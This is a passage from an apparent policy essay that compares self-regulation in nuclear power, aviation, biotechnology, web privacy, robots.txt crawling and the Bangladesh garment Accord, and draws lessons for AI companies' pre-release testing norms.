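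INPO's inspections have also missed or failed to correct serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO called this a defining moment, blamed a weak safety culture at the plant, and made recommendations to all other plants.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the regulator had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". These objections are hard to settle because INPO keeps plants' grades from the public, including people who live nearby. This secrecy may make utilities more candid with inspectors, but the public then has to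 trust the industry and the regulator to act on what the inspectors find.

Technology entrepreneurs founded many of the companies that now want to build new kinds of reactors, and these newcomers don't share the older utilities' habits. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join, but a representative of Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit fully. Some of their caution is reasonable, because INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants and most of these companies have never built a reactor.

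But one accident at a start-up could damage the whole industry. Meanwhile, the NRC is planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair thinks the industry has a strong safety culture. That culture developed under a powerful regulator and may not last if the regulator withdraws.

### Reporting mistakes in aviation

Airlines have a strong shared interest in safety, because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. In the 1950s, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. The oil spill commission notes that by 1991 there were four or five a year, although the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. The accident rate per flight had therefore fallen by more than 95%.

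Much of this came from better aircraft and government rules. The industry itself has contributed by sharing information about mistakes before they cause a crash. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes names from the reports and has no power to punish the people who file them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. European law requires people in aviation to report certain kinds of incident.

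The reports matter only if someone acts on them. American airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials study safety data together and agree on improvements through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s. The FAA says the risk of death in commercial flying fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits the team's work along with new aircraft and regulations.

Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary bodies can use AI companies' expertise to deal with new risks, but deserve more scrutiny as governments come to rely on them. They address most of their recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and the rest to national regulators.

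Incident reporting may be the easiest practice for AI companies to copy. In *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022), the World Economic Forum proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns, and another for users and people affected by AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar proposal for the EU's AI Act, which would separate incident reporting from liability and assign investigations to an independent authority. An engineer who found that testers had received the wrong version of a model could then report it without risking her job.

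Such protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate violations. NASA's system doesn't protect pilots who break the rules on purpose, and an AI company that knowingly released a model early shouldn't escape a penalty by filing a report. A reporting system could show other companies which tests had missed a danger, but it wouldn't make them wait for their own testers to finish.

The FAA has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve technical work on its behalf. The oil spill commission praised this in 2011 as a good way for government and industry to share experts. But after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that some of the employees acting for the regulator had faced conflicts of interest. AI companies' internal safety teams are in a similar position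 if nobody outside can overrule them.

### When companies do what they promised

Both the nuclear and aviation programmes operate under an active regulator. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined how regulators affect companies' promises to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study which ones complied better with the law after making such a promise.

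Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can strengthen a willing company's motives but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

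The finding about threats may seem odd, since close supervision is itself a kind of threat. A likely explanation is that a company under an explicit threat promises whatever will remove the threat, whereas a company that volunteers already intends to do some of the work. Supervision then gives the volunteer a reason to continue and some confidence that its rivals aren't cheating.

This complicates Gavoor's argument that companies regulate themselves to avoid legislation. The prospect of a law may lead companies to sign commitments without doing much testing. But a general fear of new laws is less direct than a regulator's threat against a particular factory, so the evidence from air pollution isn't conclusive for AI. King thinks that effective programmes do use the threat of regulation, or pressure from outside groups, to discipline their members. These views are compatible if the pressure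 comes after a company has made a promise and is about whether the company keeps it.

Regulators can also make the opposite mistake of treating a firm's promise as a reason to stop supervising it. In 2004, the American securities regulator let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. During the 2008 financial crisis, after banks including Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, the regulator's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

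### How AI compares

The table sets the conditions in these industries against those in AI.

| Condition | Chemicals, before 2005 | Nuclear power | Airlines | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Reputation | Reputation, liability and a joint insurer | Reputation | Reputation |
| Measurable harm | Emissions reports | Shutdowns and radiation doses | Accidents and near misses | Some incidents; little agreement on how to measure the worst risks |
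| Inspection | Self-assessment | Peer teams every two years | Government and company inspectors | Outside evaluators starting work |
| Sanction for a breach | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Fines and loss of licences | Mostly criticism; limited fines under some laws |
| Public regulator | Enforced pollution law, not the codes | Can close a plant | Can ground aircraft | Can order a model off the market in the EU; no general US licensing |
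| Rivalry | High | Traditionally low | High, but little over safety | Very high, including over release dates |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares them to nuclear utilities, since both face rare disasters that would get enormous publicity and hurt the whole industry. But AI companies have no joint insurer that could charge careless members higher premiums, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. Congress could pass one, which would give each company a financial reason to care whether its rivals had finished testing.

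Inspection is harder to copy because AI changes so quickly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and that rapid progress keeps changing what must be tested before release. INPO's inspectors could compare a reactor with dozens of similar ones and return two years later to find it largely unchanged, whereas an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period.

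Rivalry is probably the largest difference. American utilities traditionally had territories where they were the only seller and state officials set their prices, so a plant in Ohio didn't usually compete for customers with one in Georgia. When a plant struggled, other utilities could lend it their best engineers without losing any business. Utilities kept sharing safety information through INPO even after some states opened their electricity markets to competition.

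Airlines show that companies can cooperate on safety while competing for the same passengers, but an airline reveals little of commercial value when it reports a faulty valve. If OpenAI's engineers inspected an unreleased Anthropic model, they would learn what their competitor was about to sell and perhaps how to build it. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, but they lack INPO's supply of inspectors who do the same job at another company. An AI company that helped a struggling rival finish its safety tests would also help it win some of their shared customers.

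## Norms begun by scientists, web users and workers in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and airlines wrote most of their safety programmes themselves. Biologists, privacy campaigners, website owners and trade unions have tried to set rules for organisations they did not run, which is closer to what AI researchers are attempting. Some of these groups controlled money or access that the organisations needed, while others could only ask them to comply.

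### The pause on gene splicing

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and cause cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses.

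Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months, though no law required it and Berg's group couldn't punish anybody. A biologist who broke it had little to gain, because her career depended on publishing, and publishing the experiment would have revealed the breach. An AI company could hide an unfinished test much more easily.

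About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. Most of them agreed to continue under strict safeguards. For more dangerous experiments, scientists would have to use better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Blue and Hogan report that Paul Berg, one of the organizers, later said the meeting succeeded because it focused on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. A norm of testing AI models for particular dangers fits that description better than a limit on the overall pace of progress.

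In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the affected American research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. Universities had to set up committees to oversee the experiments, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's permission. NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of a division.

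*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the first guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. That history may be better evidence for co-regulation, since scientists proposed the rules and a public agency enforced them.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Members of Congress proposed extending them to private industry, but no such law passed. Some states and cities made their own rules. A 1977 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, covered every laboratory in the city. Many companies also voluntarily sent details of their experiments to NIH for approval. They had good reasons to cooperate. Congress might have extended the guidelines to them after an accident, and a company that wanted to sell a medicine would need another federal agency's approval.

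University scientists still had less freedom than their commercial rivals. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a maximum-security laboratory to work with the human gene, so they took their experiment to Porton Down, a British military research centre, where it failed. Genentech, a two-year-old company, used a gene that chemists had built from scratch. The guidelines restricted this method much less, and Genentech succeeded that summer. It might have won anyway, but the guidelines slowed its competitors more.

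OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* says that the Asilomar scientists had academic research in mind, and that standards for industry's products came later. In 2000 many of the original organisers met again, this time with ethicists, historians and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the organisers no longer thought the Asilomar model appropriate, partly because commercial interests in genetics had created conflicts of interest. AI companies employ many of their field's leading scientists, so AI today resembles genetics in 2000 more than in 1974.

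### Editing embryos for birth

Berg also helped to organise a 2015 meeting on editing human embryos with CRISPR. The resulting norm, which Reich holds up as a model for AI, forbids using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* describes it as a ban on all experiments with human embryos, but laboratories in Britain, for example, can legally edit embryos that they will never implant.

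He Jiankui, the Chinese biophysicist whose exclusion from journals and conferences Reich recalled, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not alerted the public. The scientific community could therefore shut him out only after the birth, and he seems to have expected praise. His university dismissed him, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. After his release in 2022, he set up a new laboratory.

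Companies are now also testing this norm. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that its investors included Sam Altman. American law probably restrains such a company more than journals and conferences do, because since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos.

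### Do Not Track

When a browser asks for a web page, it sends the site a few lines of information called headers. In 2009 the security researchers Christopher Soghoian, Sid Stamm and Dan Kaminsky designed a header that told sites the user did not want to be tracked. Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, recounts that Stamm built the first prototype in a few minutes. Soghoian thought the hard part would be deciding what advertising networks should do when they received the signal.

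Browser makers adopted Do Not Track quickly. Firefox offered it in January 2011, Internet Explorer and Safari followed within months, and Chrome followed in November 2012. The Federal Trade Commission had called for an industry-led scheme, and in February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade associations, promised at a White House event to honour the signal.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped to formulate Do Not Track, thinks advertisers negotiated because of the prospect of legislation. Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web* quotes him as saying that when Congress passed nothing, the long negotiations helped the industry "to create the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process".

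Those negotiations took place in a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. By March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences and still had not agreed on what "tracking" meant. Companies paid lawyers and lobbyists to attend, while privacy campaigners volunteered. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford student who took part, thought the advertisers had sent so many people in order to block any agreement they disliked. Some company representatives worried more about each other, since a standard could favour one company's business over another's. Advertisers could keep tracking people while the talks continued.

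In May 2012, Microsoft gave advertisers a better argument against Do Not Track by deciding to turn it on by default in its next browser. The Digital Advertising Alliance (2012) objected immediately, because the signal was supposed to express a user's choice and a site could no longer tell whether the user had made one. The alliance left the working group in September 2013, complaining that the group had not defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Swire (2013), a law professor who had just stepped down as the group's co-chair, denied that he had dismissed the alliance's proposals. But he too saw no workable path to a standard that both advertisers and privacy campaigners would support.

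A few well-known sites, including Twitter and Pinterest, honoured the signal, but Twitter stopped in May 2017 because the industry had not agreed on a standard. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019, explaining that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

Hoyt cites a finding by the search company DuckDuckGo that about 23% of American adults had turned on Do Not Track by late 2018. But advertising networks earn their money from advertisers, and users could rarely tell which networks were ignoring their requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tried to penalise those networks with Privacy Badger. This browser add-on blocked trackers unless their owners promised to honour Do Not Track, but too few people used it for advertisers to care.

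Browser and phone makers had many more users and could impose restrictions without asking advertisers. By 2019 Safari and Firefox were blocking many of the cookies that let companies follow people between sites. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. That estimate gives some idea of how much advertising companies stood to lose by honoring Do Not Track. Apple earned little from such tracking, but Google depends on advertising, and it abandoned its announced plan to remove tracking cookies from Chrome.

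Campaigners have since won legal backing for a similar signal, Global Privacy Control. California requires businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, describes it as a success where Do Not Track failed, because the state can punish companies that ignore it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to a settlement over ignoring the signal.

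But many companies still ignore the new signal. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, used a program to visit 11,708 sites. Of the 3,566 relevant sites where they could check the response in April 2024, 45% fully opted users out. CalMatters (2026) reports that the privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian internet address with the signal turned on. Google still tracked the visitor in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies to run its services. A cookie doesn't prove that a company sold anyone's data, so these figures may overstate how often companies broke the law.

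Penalties have been small. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million for failing to honour opt-out requests fully, the largest settlement under the state's privacy law at that point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). Disney takes in about that much every 15 minutes. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that every browser must offer the signal from 2027. This will make requests more common but won't by itself make companies obey them.

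### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Website owners have an older way of asking companies to limit what they collect. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each site keep a plain text file, robots.txt, listing which pages should be avoided by crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages. Crawlers are supposed to read the file first and follow it, but the file can't stop one that doesn't.

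Search companies mostly complied, because the arrangement suited both sides. The companies needed pages to list, and the sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI companies also need the pages, but they send fewer visitors back. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits when Google showed no AI summary and in 8% when it showed one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since people may get summaries for questions that need less reading anyway.

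Many site owners have responded by restricting AI crawlers. In April 2023, these restrictions covered almost none of the text in several large training datasets. A year later, they covered more than 5% of all tokens in those datasets and over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of top sites named AI crawlers in their restrictions and another 27.2% barred all crawlers. An AI company that follows the norm therefore loses some of the best text on the web, which rivals can still collect by ignoring the norm.

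The main measurements of what crawlers do come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge them. It compares the pages that bots request from its customers' sites with the instructions in robots.txt:

| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI bot scrapes that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
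| First half of 2026, Europe | Identified AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages | About 15% |

According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), the rate at which AI bots ignored websites' instructions had already quadrupled from an earlier 3.3% by the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports the rate for the end of the year, when ChatGPT had the worst record. The lower rate for 2026 doesn't show that companies have improved, because it covers one region and only bots that fetch individual pages. Fernandez (2026), in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, adds that some of these bots ignored the instructions on about half of the sites that named them, and others on fewer than 15%.

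TollBit profits when publishers worry about bots, and its customers may attract more scraping than most sites. Academic research has been somewhat more favourable to the AI companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another in which AI bots' compliance was moderate. Some apparent violations came from bots that pretended to belong to someone else, so a site owner who sees that a bot has ignored her instructions may not know who is responsible.

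Companies also disagree about what the norm covers. In December 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that the bot which fetches pages for ChatGPT users complies with robots.txt, PPC Land reports. It now argues that the rules may not apply when a person requests the page. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google adopted a similar one in March 2026. As with the word "tracking", these companies have interpreted an old term in the way that restricts them least. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. OpenAI's argument is partly reasonable, because an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either, but a site loses a reader if ChatGPT summarises the page for her, whether or not she asked it to.

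Site owners have therefore begun to rely less on asking AI bots to stay away and more on blocking them. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in one year. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way to charge crawlers for access. Some bots get past such blocks by posing as human visitors. Small sites also can't easily block Google, because doing so may remove them from its search results.

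Large publishers can sell AI companies access to their content instead of trying to keep them out. News Corp's 2024 licensing deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, but the owner of a small blog has nothing comparable to offer. Other companies have gone to court. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputed the claims. A robots.txt file alone may not help much in court. In a case against OpenAI in late 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the file does not control access to a site in the sense copyright law requires, and compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

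### The Bangladesh Accord

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories under a European business group's code of conduct, but the code did not require them to check the building's structure.

Three weeks later, the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with a group of clothing brands. About 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M, Primark and Adidas, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*. The Accord was a contract, and it worked roughly as follows:

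1. **Inspection.** Independent engineers checked each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards and published what they found.
2. **Repair.** The factory agreed to a plan with deadlines. Its customers had to offer commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.
3. **Loss of business.** If a factory refused to make the repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
4. **Arbitration.** If a brand failed to do its part, the unions could take it to arbitrators, whose decision a court could enforce.

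Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to the legal liability and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also hired engineers, published reports and cut off factories that would not make repairs. But companies ran it, and the unions could not take a member to arbitration.

The two programmes reported similar results. By late 2018 the Accord had inspected more than 1,600 factories, which had fixed about 90% of the hazards engineers found on their first visits. When the Alliance closed that December, it said its more than 600 factories had completed 93% of their repairs. It had barred its members from buying from 178 other factories.

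These figures are evidence against the idea that only a binding contract could have made the companies act. However, each programme reported on its own work, and they shared many factories, so some of the Alliance's repairs were also the Accord's. In 2016 labour-rights groups used the Accord's public reports to check 175 shared factories and found that well over half still lacked adequate fire exits. The Alliance might also have achieved less if journalists had not been able to compare it with a stricter programme.

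The contract mattered most for brands that fell behind. In 2016 the unions began arbitration against two of them. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the two sides disputed whether the brands had made suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had offered terms that let the suppliers afford the work. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims. Both brands settled within five months, before the hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018).

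One brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. The arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract, and they kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers could not punish them. Still, both brands had met their settlement terms by June 2018. A union official said a settlement of this size was "unthinkable" before the Accord.

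Many of the brands signed again when the first agreement expired in 2018, and a further agreement followed in 2021. So the Accord passes the third test better than most voluntary schemes, though it required little of each brand. Signatories paid at most $500,000 a year towards the inspections, and the factories paid most of the cost of repairs.

### What outsiders could withhold

| Norm | What its supporters could withhold | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of compliance |
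|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | Grants, but not from private companies | Usually, once scientists published | A delay of some months, then safer laboratories |
| No births from edited embryos | Publication and invitations | Only after the fact | Low so far |
| Do Not Track | Almost nothing | Rarely | Billions of dollars for the largest advertising companies |
| robots.txt | Access, if the site could block the crawler | Yes, but not always who was responsible | Low for search companies, higher for AI companies |
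| Bangladesh Accord | Orders from factories; arbitration against brands | Yes, through published inspections | Low for brands, higher for factories |

Cost alone explains much of why companies follow some norms and not others. Search companies followed robots.txt for years without a contract or a regulator because ignoring it would have gained them little. But factories in Bangladesh made expensive repairs because refusing would have lost them most of their Western customers at once. An expensive norm can survive if the people behind it control something worth even more to the company.

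Business customers could try a version of the Accord with AI companies. Suppose customers who provide 30% of a company's $10 billion quarterly revenue had contracts that let them stop paying for a quarter if it released a model before its testers had finished. The company would lose $3 billion if they all stopped, about what a three-month head start was worth in the earlier estimate. Customers who provide 10% of its revenue would have to stop paying for three quarters to cause the same loss. Either group would also need another supplier that had waited for its testers, or be able to manage without one. Separate contracts would be safer under antitrust law than an organised boycott.

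The harder part would be getting customers to want such contracts. After people found clothing brands' labels in the rubble of Rana Plaza, the brands had to explain to shoppers why they had bought from those factories. But if someone used an untested AI model to attack a hospital, few people would ask which banks had been paying for the model.
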